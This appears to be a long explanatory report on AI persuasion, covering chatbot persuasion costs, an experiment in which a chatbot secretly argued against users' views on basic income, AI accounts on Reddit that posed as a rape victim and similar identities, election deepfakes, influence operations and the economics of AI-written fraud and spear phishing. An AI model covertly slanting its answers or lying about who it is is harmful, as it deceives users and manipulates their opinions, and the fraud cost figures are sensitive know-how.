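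The comparison figure for ordinary campaigning, $100 per supporter gained, comes from a similar calculation. Campaign professionals say that YouTube advertisements viewers can't skip cost about $50 per thousand views, or five cents a view. Because real viewers are less attentive than participants in an experiment, Chen and colleagues assumed that they respond only 1% as strongly. On that assumption, an advertisement changes the opinion of 0.05% of viewers, so a campaign has to buy 2,000 views to gain one supporter.

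The comparison depends on assuming that only 1% of the advertisement's experimental effect would survive in the real world. Chen and colleagues had asked 12 experts for this figure, and 1% was the lowest answer. The median answer, 14%, would make the advertisement cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. The chatbots' effect was not reduced at all, even though a person who typed one line on Facebook counted as having had the full conversation. Applying the same 14% to the chatbots would raise their cost to between $340 and $530 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues are open about these assumptions, and they noticed that people on Prolific engaged with the chatbot more willingly than people who came from Meta. Hedrih adds that participants who know they are in a scientific study may take the AI to be neutral. The headline claim that chatbots persuade voters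 for half to three-quarters of the usual price is therefore close to the best case for chatbots.

In the 2026 experiments, newer chatbots were about one and a half times as persuasive as an advertisement on the immigration question, while older models had only matched one. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost per voter would drop by about a third. But a campaign would still struggle to find people to talk to. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering a dollar, only 73 (fewer than one in a hundred) typed two or more messages. A campaign that paid all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 active users in the United States to chat would gain about 5,500 votes before running out of people to recruit there.

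Chen and colleagues conclude that traditional campaigning is much easier to scale. This is probably right, but their numbers don't show it clearly. They calculate that showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would gain about 57,000 votes, while a month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and gain 21,000. The two methods gain about the same number of votes per person reached. Traditional advertising does better only if it is more effective than the most pessimistic expert guessed. With the median guess of 14%, the same month on YouTube would gain almost 300,000 votes.

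### An assistant with hidden instructions

All of these prices are for persuading strangers. A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to pay to reach its users, and it could make the chatbot favour one side without telling them. Something similar happened, clumsily, in May 2025, when xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball.

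Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested a subtler version. They built their own chatbot service with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota inviting them to use it. Only 4,423 people enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand, even though the study paid participants. New users could import their preferences from their usual AI, and they spent four weeks getting used to the service before the experiment began in August 2026.

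The subject was universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment from the government to everyone. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have fixed opinions about it and because it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money or automation. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the first group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's existing view of basic income. It was to do so in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. The second group used the same chatbot without those instructions. The third group also used the ordinary chatbot but finished with a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income, like those in laboratory experiments. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

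| Group | People assigned | Effect in standard deviations (95% range) | Effect on support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 1,422 | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 632 | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Ordinary chatbot only | 1,106 | Comparison group | Comparison group |

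On the five-point scale, the covert effect is 0.05 points and the open one 0.49. The covert effect is only just statistically significant by the test Velez and colleagues used. They had predicted its direction in advance, so they tested only for an effect in that direction, whereas the usual 95% range reaches down to zero. None of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected any effect. The data are compatible with no covert effect, but also with a shift of more than three percentage points on the yes-or-no question, which would be a lot in an election.

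### Too rare, or too weak?

Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the covert group's 92,308 conversations. The team had expected almost everyone in the group to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. By the end, 40% of the covert group had still never seen basic income mentioned.

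Rarity can't fully explain the small effect, though. By Velez and colleagues' count, the secret instructions raised the share of people who encountered the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If encountering it had been as effective as the open conversation, which shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, the average effect would have been about half that, or 0.18. The actual effect was less than a fifth of 0.18. The researchers estimate that the people who encountered the argument shifted by 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings encountered it more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their opinions shifted no more.

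The covert persuasion was weak as well as rare. A typical covert conversation contained only 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in an open one, so it gave the user little to think about. The chatbot also argued weakly against basic income, often describing the policy's benefits before expressing doubts.

But part of the gap comes from when the effects were measured. The team questioned people immediately after the open conversation, whereas the covert remarks could be weeks old by the final survey, so their effect had time to fade. The fairest comparison is with people who had given the chatbot an opening to mention basic income in the 24 hours before the survey. Among them, the estimated effect of meeting the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. This estimate is rough because the team had not planned the analysis in advance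 and people's own behaviour determined who was in the subgroup. It still suggests that the tenfold difference reflects how seldom the subject arose, how little the chatbot said about it and how much people had forgotten. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later, which would have shown how fast the effect of the open conversation faded, but they dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

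A pilot test on the same service supports this reading. For about a week in July, the team paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had secret instructions to stress the benefits of social media to half of them and to give the rest a balanced account. Attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations. The difference between the groups was 0.10 three weeks later and had practically vanished after nine weeks. Hidden persuasion can work reasonably well once the user is talking about the subject, so the bottleneck is strongest for subjects that people don't bring up.

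Specific political topics rarely come up in conversations with chatbots. On the experimental service, immigration accounted for 0.3% of conversations and abortion for 0.04%. Velez and colleagues also cite figures from Anthropic for late September 2026, weeks before a national election, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and one in 10,000 asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Conversations touching on politics, public policy or social issues of any kind made up nearly 6%. A company that slanted its chatbot on all these subjects would therefore have more chances to influence users than one that slanted it on a single issue, but it would also leave more evidence for outsiders to find.

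Velez and colleagues think that customers would punish such a company. Compared with users of the ordinary chatbot, the covert group rated theirs as slightly more biased and more inclined to persuade, and were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were 0.12 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Yet the covert group trusted the service just as much and sent about as many messages. The study paid them to stay, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to what ordinary customers would do, but so far the only evidence for a commercial penalty is these small differences in survey ratings.

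The experiment could overestimate or underestimate the danger. Basic income should be easier to argue about than abortion, and the payments and suggested topics probably created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would. On the other hand, the instructions were deliberately restrained, and the team did not train the models to persuade, which a determined company could do. The participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. They had also used the service for only a month before the covert persuasion began, whereas many people have used their usual assistant for years.

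### A million texts and a million users

Putting these findings into the formula illustrates the scale, but the result is not a forecast because the numbers come from different studies, countries and subjects.

Suppose a campaign uses AI to text a million voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a campaign gives a language model approved material and instructions for engaging voters, and the system can then hold thousands of conversations a day. If 1.7% of the voters reply, the chatbot has 17,000 people to talk to. If it is as persuasive as the chatbots that discussed the minimum wage with paid volunteers, it changes the position of 13.6% of those who reply, or about 2,300 people. If about 40% of the effect survives the first month, as it did in the large British experiment, about 920 people remain persuaded, less than 0.1% of the voters who received a text.

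Even the estimate of 920 people may be too high, because some replies will be requests to stop texting. Tadepalli reports that only 10% to 20% of the voters who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. If only those voters had a proper conversation, the lasting gain would be between about 90 and 190 people. The true gain for such a campaign is probably somewhere between that range and 920, since the experiments produced their effects in about ten minutes, not an hour.

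Suppose an assistant has a million users and its owner gives it hidden instructions. If covert persuasion moves opinion by one percentage point, as in the eight-week experiment, 10,000 people change position, about eleven times as many as the texting campaign gained.

The assistant achieves this despite being a much weaker persuader because it starts with everyone, whereas the texting campaign loses 983,000 people at the first step, before its skill at arguing can make any difference. The one-point effect is also an average over all users, including those who never saw the subject mentioned, so it doesn't need to be reduced further to account for people who didn't engage. The assistant would need an effect of only 0.09 percentage points to match the 920 people of the texting campaign. By a rough calculation, an experiment like that of Velez and colleagues would need more than two million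 participants to detect an effect that small. Covert persuasion could therefore be too weak to detect in any affordable study and still outperform a campaign that uses a far more persuasive chatbot.

The experiment also leaves the figure of 10,000 uncertain. The result for a million users could be anything from a gain of 37,000 people to a backlash of 16,000. The chatbot in the experiment argued against each user's own opinion, whereas a company with a cause would push everyone in the same direction, and users who already agreed would have no position to change. If users were evenly split at the start, the gain would be closer to 5,000. Some of that gain would fade unless the assistant kept making its case, which it could do even after a phone campaign had run out of numbers to call.

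The two cases also differ in who could carry them out. Anyone with a modest budget can send texts, but only the company that runs an assistant, or somebody with power over that company, can change what it tells all its users. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* is sceptical about mass persuasion in general, but it names state control over AI development as a danger, because governments could build their preferred version of events into the technology. The bottleneck argument explains well why outsiders struggle to get attention, but it offers much less reassurance about organisations that already have it.

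### A forum where people had come to argue

Attention is also easy to get in places where people ask for counterarguments. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, users post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a point called a delta to anyone who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to challenge users' opinions there.

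Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the archive that the forum's moderators later released, which contains 1,532 comments by 33 accounts. For each post, language models drafted 16 replies, another model judged a tournament between them, and the winning reply appeared after a random delay. In one version of the experiment, the system also guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts and tailored the reply to match. The models were instructed not to prioritise ethical considerations, and in 43% of comments the AI claimed a personal identity. Linch's examples include a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

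The accounts reportedly earned between 6 and 12 deltas each. Linch cites a report that this put them at the 98th percentile of the forum's users, and contrasts it with an earlier OpenAI test in which paid raters placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. The two percentiles aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's raters judged how good an argument looked, while a delta records that the person being persuaded changed their mind. Linch's stronger point is that people who use AI to persuade for bad ends will also lie about who is speaking, so an experiment that allowed such lies is in one respect more realistic than a properly conducted one.

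The forum experiment does show that undisclosed AI can change the minds of people in public who aren't being paid to listen, which is evidence that the laboratory results are not purely a product of the laboratory. It is hardly evidence against the bottleneck argument, though, because the people who posted wanted replies and had declared themselves open to changing their minds, and both conditions are scarce elsewhere. The accounts also reached only 1,515 discussions in four months. Awarding a delta is a public courtesy in a community that values open-mindedness, and nobody checked later whether the new opinions had lasted.

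The archive also doesn't show what made the comments persuasive. It doesn't record which model or method produced each comment, so Jaidka and Ahmed could describe the tactics but not measure whether profiling the users helped. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only in March 2025, after it had ended. When the moderators made it public in April, Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", the company banned the accounts, and the researchers' draft paper became publicly unavailable.

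In an experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, half of the first set of chatbots introduced themselves as human and half as AI. The two groups were equally persuasive, both immediately and five weeks later. So if the false identities helped the AI persuade people on Reddit, it probably wasn't merely because they thought it was human. A more likely explanation is that the AI claimed to have lived through what was being discussed, which is hard for a stranger on the internet to check and awkward to dispute.

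## What have elections and covert influence campaigns shown so far?

Nobody has shown that AI persuasion decided an election, and most of the covert influence campaigns caught using AI found almost no audience. This supports the view that the risk can be contained, but less strongly than supporters of that view suggest. Polls and election results would probably reveal a ten-point effect, but they can't reveal a half-point effect, which would be enough to change the outcome of a very close race.

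### Advertisements and text messages in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns first used AI on a large scale before the congressional elections of November 2026. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Spending certainly grew enormously, but the comparison implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 on such ads in 2024, which is suspiciously little.

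The $187 million is a minimum figure from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. The group's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that researchers followed news reports about AI ads, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer and watched for visible signs of AI. They had found 33 ads by May and at least 164 by early September. Searching for disclaimers misses many AI ads, because more than 70% of AI campaign videos had none, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

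Michael Franz, co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, says in its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that the team catches obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses of AI. The team would probably not count an ad scripted by a chatbot. Its count could therefore exaggerate the Republican share if Democrats used AI in less obvious ways, though Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that Democrats, with few exceptions, weren't using AI in ads.

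James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, was one of the most deepfaked politicians of the campaign, according to Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. PolitiFact found that clips of him reading out his own X posts were fake, though the posts were real. In June the state's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, posted an AI image of what appeared to be a female version of Talarico. In November Talarico won his race and Abbott lost his. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in advertising.

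A few campaigns also had chatbots text voters. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in a heavily Republican part of West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" but used the chatbots so that voters would feel listened to. Tadepalli reports a 1.7% response rate, though other campaigns may have done better or worse. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) found that some people in the industry expected the technology to revolutionise campaigning, while others thought political texts were an annoying and limited tool that AI wouldn't improve. A chatbot can be useful to a campaign even if it persuades no one, because it records what each voter cares about.

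### Does the missing late swing show that AI failed?

Tadepalli takes the results as evidence that AI messages did not change many minds. If they had, there should have been a late swing towards Republicans, who sent most of them, and the polls would have partly missed it. Republicans should therefore have done better than their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

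This is a weak test because most of the AI advertising ran before the final polls. The Wesleyan researchers had identified just under $80 million of it by early September, and the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) gives $137 million by mid-October, almost three-quarters of the final $187 million. Any effect of those ads would already have shown up in the final polls, so a late swing could only reveal the effect of the last quarter of the spending.

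The polling error also seems to have had little to do with persuasion. Morris (2026) calculates in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* that Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points on average. Since 1998, the typical miss has been 2.8 points in either direction. Morris mainly blames the models that pollsters use to guess who will vote. Among people who said in September and October that they would definitely vote, Democrats led by 15.2 points, close to their projected winning margin of about 14.

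Those definite voters provide a better test than the one Tadepalli proposes, because their answers show roughly what the electorate thought before the election. They make a large late swing in either direction unlikely, though there may have been a small one towards Republicans. In mid-October, 9% of definite voters who had backed Trump in 2024 said they would vote for a Democrat in the House elections. In a survey of people who voted, 7% of Trump's 2024 supporters had done so. The difference is within the margin of error, and even if it is real, disgruntled supporters often return to their party at the end of a campaign.

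A bigger problem is that nearly all the AI advertising came from Republicans, in a terrible year for them. Political Wire's *A First Look at How the Polls Did* (2026) quotes the Pew Research Center, which describes deep dissatisfaction with Trump, particularly over the economy, and much greater enthusiasm among Democrats. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads. They might have lost by more, or by less if the ads annoyed people. Democrats hoped the ads would hurt Republicans. Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that Democrats were using the ads to portray Republicans as a party that doesn't care about the truth.

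Campaigns spend most where they expect a close race, so comparing states doesn't settle the question. The polls underestimated Talarico by about nine points in Texas, which would fit a backlash against deepfakes, but they were wrong by about as much in North Carolina and by almost ten points in Georgia. A gap between polls and results can come from late events or from the polls themselves, the political scientist Costas Panagopoulos said in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026).

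AI advertising was also a small part of the campaign. In the two weeks to 11 October, the two sides spent $463 million on ads in Senate races, about two and a half times what all the AI ads the researchers identified had cost by the end of October. AI made the pictures in those ads, but viewers couldn't argue with it or ask it questions, unlike people in the experiments where AI was so persuasive. The midterms are therefore decent evidence that deepfake advertising doesn't give campaigns a decisive advantage, but much weaker evidence about persuasive chatbots, which few voters encountered.

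### The elections of 2024 and 2025

AI did not play an outsized role in spreading misinformation in the 2024 American election, though many people had expected it to cause trouble by then. Before the election, experts had warned about deepfakes of candidates and sixteen states had passed laws on AI in campaigns, as PolitiFact recounts. People who wanted to mislead voters mostly used older methods, such as real pictures with false descriptions.

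Researchers who counted cases elsewhere found much the same. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, identified 27 viral pieces of AI-generated disinformation across the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections. Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure, and fact-checkers see little of what people send each other privately, but the true share would have to be many times higher for AI content to have been a major part of election misinformation.

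In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024) examined cases from around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI newsreaders to avoid government reprisals. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have produced most of the deceptive examples cheaply without AI. This is a good argument about fake pictures and recordings, which people could make before AI, but it doesn't apply to conversations, because nobody could previously hold a million of them at once.

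Two well-known deepfakes seem to have failed, though the candidates they targeted won so easily that the results can't rule out a small effect, such as the loss of one vote in a hundred. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a fake Joe Biden told them to save their vote for November. Biden won the primary easily, even though his supporters had to write in his name. In October 2025, a few days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news report showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote.

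Few campaigns used AI in 2024, so that year's elections also provide little evidence of how effective it can be. A November 2025 study cited by PolitiFact found that campaigns had been wary of AI because they feared a backlash from the media and the public.

### Romania's annulled election

Romania is the most commonly cited counterexample. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider whom most polls had put in single digits, came first in the opening round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024, with 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. On 6 December, two days before the second round, the Constitutional Court annulled the election, citing undeclared funding and the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence".

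The intelligence files that the government released contain much more about accounts and money than about AI. They describe about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and one person who had paid TikTok users $381,000 to promote Georgescu. An organiser could have done all of this in 2016, before today's generative AI tools existed. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that the National Liberal Party, a mainstream rival, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that helped Georgescu, which weakens the claim that a single foreign plot was responsible.

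AI did matter in one sense, because TikTok's recommendation algorithm showed people a great many of Georgescu's videos. Its influence over who gets attention is a serious problem, but it doesn't show that AI-written messages persuaded anyone. The files also contain no estimate of how many votes the campaign changed. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone.

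Romania repeated the election in May 2025 without Georgescu, whom the authorities had barred. Another far-right candidate, George Simion, won 41% in the first round but lost the second. Anger at the annulment probably helped him. Even so, it's more likely that many Romanians already wanted a candidate of this kind and found one on TikTok than that a few weeks of videos created that much support.

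### Why some scholars think the fears are overblown

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made this point more generally in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), calling fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation "overblown". They considered whether AI could make things worse by producing more misinformation, better misinformation, or misinformation tailored to each person.

On quantity, they replied that false stories were already plentiful and that most people ignored them. People who read a lot of misinformation tend to be strongly partisan or distrust institutions, and they seek it out. Demand is the limit, so additional false stories mostly go unread. On quality, they pointed out that image editing had been easy for decades and that a false story's success depends more on an eager audience than on polish. On tailoring, they argued that a propagandist still has to get the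 message to the right person, and that even then the evidence for targeted political messages was modest. In later experiments, personal data made chatbots only slightly more persuasive, which supports their argument about tailoring.

Most of the evidence that demand for fake news is limited predates the AI boom. Jennifer Allen and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, estimated that fake news made up 0.15% of what Americans read and watched each day. Nir Grinberg and colleagues (2019) found that 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources during the 2016 American election. If AI had doubled the supply of fake news and everyone had consumed twice as much of it, it would still have made up 0.3% of the average American's media diet.

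These figures cover only articles from websites known for publishing falsehoods. The share of false stories in people's reading is a poor measure of how misled they are, because accurate stories can mislead too. In a later study of Facebook posts about Covid vaccines, Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) estimated that unflagged posts raising doubts about the vaccines did 46 times as much to discourage vaccination as posts flagged as false by fact-checkers, mainly because many more people saw the unflagged posts. One of the most widely seen was a newspaper's accurate report that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination.

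The demand argument is also weaker for chatbots than for articles. Someone who never clicks on a conspiracy website may still ask a chatbot about vaccines or candidates, and will then read the answer. Simon, Altay and Mercier were writing about misinformation that first has to reach an audience, and they have mostly been right about that in the three years since.

### How far do covert campaigns spread?

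Influence operations face the same shortage of attention, and their organisers also have to hide who they are. Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, proposed the Breakout Scale in 2020 as a way of comparing them. It has six categories:

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | It stays within one community on one platform |
| 2 | It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading on any of them |
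| 3 | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat its claims |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians repeat its claims |
| 6 | It provokes a government response or other concrete action, or leads to calls for violence |

None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report, from May 2024, scored above 2. One of them, a Russian operation that OpenAI named Bad Grammar, posted political comments on Telegram about Ukraine, Moldova, the Baltic states and the United States. Its operators carelessly published a chatbot's explanation that it couldn't play the character they had asked for. Tadepalli calls many operations "*hilariously* ineffective" and notes that they had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

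Later reports describe more ambitious operations, but few successes. In 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas on Facebook and X for several clients. Claude wrote comments and decided when each persona should comment, like or share. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. In February 2026, Google's threat intelligence group reported that propagandists from several countries were using its Gemini models for research, translation and writing, but that it had seen no breakthrough in what their campaigns could do.

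OpenAI's report from the same month is less comforting. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports also described a much larger effort, with hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts, which OpenAI discovered only because of the editing requests.

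Some influence operations were also ineffective before AI. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) compared Americans' Twitter feeds in 2016 with their survey answers and found no meaningful relationship between seeing posts from Russia's fake accounts and changes in attitudes or voting. People wrote those posts, and poor writing was probably never the main problem, so better writing by AI may not help such operations much.

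One exception is DCWeekly, a website with links to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In 2023 it published a false story that associates of Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with American aid. Several American politicians repeated or alluded to the story, including JD Vance, then a senator, which would put the operation in category 5. AI helped fill the site with ordinary-looking news. Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative propaganda* that the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects after it started using AI, and that readers in an experiment found the articles as persuasive and credible as before. This doesn't prove that the yacht story needed AI, but it shows how AI can lower an operation's costs without making any single message better, which can free money for the parts that work.

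### What detection misses

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by more than a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the nearest thing to an official consensus. It concludes from the evidence so far that people use AI for manipulation in the real world, but that this isn't yet widespread and may grow as systems improve.

The main objection to such findings is that researchers can only count the operations they detect, which are probably the clumsy ones. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can each see what happens on their own systems, but not what someone does with an open-weight model on a private computer.

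The objection is correct, but it has limits. An operation that changed millions of people's views through public posts would have to be visible to millions of people, and journalists and rival governments would be looking for it. Reaching that many people secretly is therefore much harder on social media than in private conversations with a chatbot, which outsiders can't read.

Leaked documents provide another check, because they don't depend on catching an operation through its mistakes. In 2024, journalists obtained internal files from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company behind a long-running campaign of fake news sites. The disinformation researcher Thomas Rid read them and concluded that the company exaggerated its success to its funders, partly by counting Western articles that exposed it as successes. This suggests that operators often don't know whether they are persuading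 anyone, and that governments will keep paying for operations that don't work, so growing budgets are poor evidence of success.

The Breakout Scale measures how far a message spreads, not whether anyone believes it, so a post that millions of people share to mock it can score highly. The personas Anthropic found would score poorly even if they were slowly winning people over, and Anthropic thought their operators cared more about lasting relationships than about going viral. The eight-week experiment with hidden persuasion suggests that this slow approach is weak, but it tested an assistant rather than a persona posing as a friend.

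### Doubting genuine evidence

AI could also do harm by making people doubt what is true, even if it persuades no one of anything false. Once everyone knows that recordings can be faked, a guilty politician can dismiss a real one as fake. Lawyers Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend." In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated.

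The liar's dividend seems real but limited. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno showed more than 15,000 Americans real scandals involving politicians, followed in some cases by the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen a video. Most of that research took place before convincing AI video was common, so people may be readier to doubt a video now.

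General distrust is harder to measure. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) showed about 2,000 British people versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. Few were fooled, but many were left unsure, and they trusted news on social media less. A March 2026 Marist poll, cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, found that 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Stanford law professor Nate Persily said that Americans were already losing faith in institutions to tell them what is true, and that AI makes this worse.

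He may well be right, but trust was falling long before anyone could generate a video with AI, and nobody has separated AI's share of the decline from other causes. Warnings about AI may themselves contribute to the decline, since people can learn to distrust everything from an alarming news report as easily as from a deepfake. Polling errors and the Breakout Scale would never show this kind of slow, widespread harm, so the good results on those measures are no reason to dismiss it.

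### What would show that either side is wrong?

The record so far counts against large effects, as the containment side would expect. If AI were changing many votes, candidates with more AI behind them would keep doing better than expected, and influence operations would be climbing the Breakout Scale as models improved. Neither has happened. But if AI were moving half a percent of voters, the effect would go unnoticed, because polls routinely miss by several times that much.

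People who fear AI influence campaigns have the opposite difficulty. If they attribute every failure to clumsiness and assume that every success stays hidden, no evidence could count against their view. They should say what would change their minds. Repeated leaks showing that well-funded operations had found no effect might be enough, but a series of properly controlled trials in real campaigns would be a better test.

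Such trials are possible because American states keep public records of who voted, though not of how they voted. A campaign could have a chatbot text a randomly chosen group of its supporters, then compare turnout between everyone it texted, including those who ignored the message, and those it didn't text. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of half a percentage point, it would need about 160,000 people in each group, which is feasible in a large state. Measuring changes in preference would also require a survey, which would cost more. A foreign government running a covert operation could run the same kind of trial, but it would have no reason to publish the results.

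## Does fraud escape the argument, since a few victims are enough?

Much of the argument that scarce attention keeps AI persuasion small doesn't apply to fraud, because a fraudster can make money even when nearly everyone ignores the message. Fraud still faces other limits, because banks and employers can check a payment or an identity without judging how convincing the message was. British losses to impersonation have fallen while AI has improved. But losses to investment and romance scams, in which victims pay the person they meant to pay, are at record highs.

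### Why a tiny success rate can pay

A campaign that texts a million voters and wins over 920 of them, as in the earlier example, has largely wasted its money, but a fraudster who took $1,000 from each of 920 people would have $920,000. We should expect a lower success rate for fraud, because getting someone's savings is harder than shifting their opinion, but a fraudster can do well with a much lower rate. The deception also only needs to last until the victim pays.

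Fraudsters also choose their targets, so the average effects in experiments are a poor guide to fraud. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, mainly in Southeast Asia, for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Workers asked each new contact about their job, family and investments, and dropped people who had little money, seldom replied or kept raising doubts.

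The lowest success rate at which a fraud covers its costs is easy to calculate:

break-even success rate = cost per contact ÷ average takings per victim

Suppose a person earning $10 an hour needs half an hour to research a target and write a tailored email, so each email costs $5. An AI system does the same job for three cents, according to figures that Phishing Tackle, a security training company, reports from a large 2026 experiment. Suppose also that a fraudster sends 100,000 emails and each victim loses $1,000.

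| | Human writer | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per email | $5 | $0.03 |
| Cost of 100,000 emails | $500,000 | $3,000 |
| Break-even success rate | 1 in 200 | About 1 in 33,000 |
| Result if 1 recipient in 10,000 pays | Loss of $490,000 | Profit of $7,000 |

AI lowers the cost of a personalised message towards that of spam. It changes little for fraudsters who send everyone the same text, because that was already almost free.

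The table leaves out the cost of answering replies. If one recipient in a hundred writes back and each reply takes $20 worth of a person's time, the 1,000 replies cost $20,000 to answer, twice what the ten victims pay. An AI that handled them for five cents each, roughly what Chen and colleagues paid to run a political chat, would cost $50. For frauds that need a long conversation, automating the conversation therefore matters more than automating the first message. It could also make it profitable for gangs to pursue people they now drop as too poor or too doubtful.

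Defences also reduce the profit from fraud. If banks stopped 70% of the payments, the average takings would fall to $300 and the AI campaign in the table would only break even. But its break-even success rate would be 1 in 10,000, still fifty times lower than the human writer's with no bank checks. Blocking a fixed share of payments therefore protects many victims, but makes cheap fraud unprofitable only if success rates are already very low.

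### Targeted phishing

Phishing means tricking someone into opening a harmful link or giving away a password, usually by email. Spear phishing targets a particular person. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), which first circulated in 2024, suggests that AI had already matched human experts at spear phishing by then. In its experiment, 12% of people clicked the link in a control email, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% when a person helped the AI. With 101 participants in four groups, the experiment could have missed a 20-point gap between the AI and the experts, but both did better than the control emails by too much to be chance.

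A much larger test has since replaced it as the best evidence. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) collected personal information by searching for people's email addresses, with nothing else to start from, and had a language model write to about 7,700 people. The recipients were employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, according to Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026). The personalised messages had nearly three times the click rate of generic ones. This advantage is smaller than in the earlier experiment, and probably more realistic.

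Personal details seem to work partly by lowering suspicion. When participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) rated 35 AI-written emails, they found the more personalised ones less suspicious (a correlation of −0.49). This matters for staff training because much of it still teaches people to look for clumsy, generic messages.

Clicking on a phishing link doesn't always lead to a loss, though. In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, phishing was the most common complaint, with 191,561 cases. It accounted for only $216 million, or 1% of reported losses, and phishing complaints had fallen by more than a third since 2023. The loss figure is low partly because a stolen password can lead to a bigger theft that is recorded under another heading. Still, if cheap AI phishing had caused many more successful attacks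 on the public, it would be odd for complaints to fall that much.

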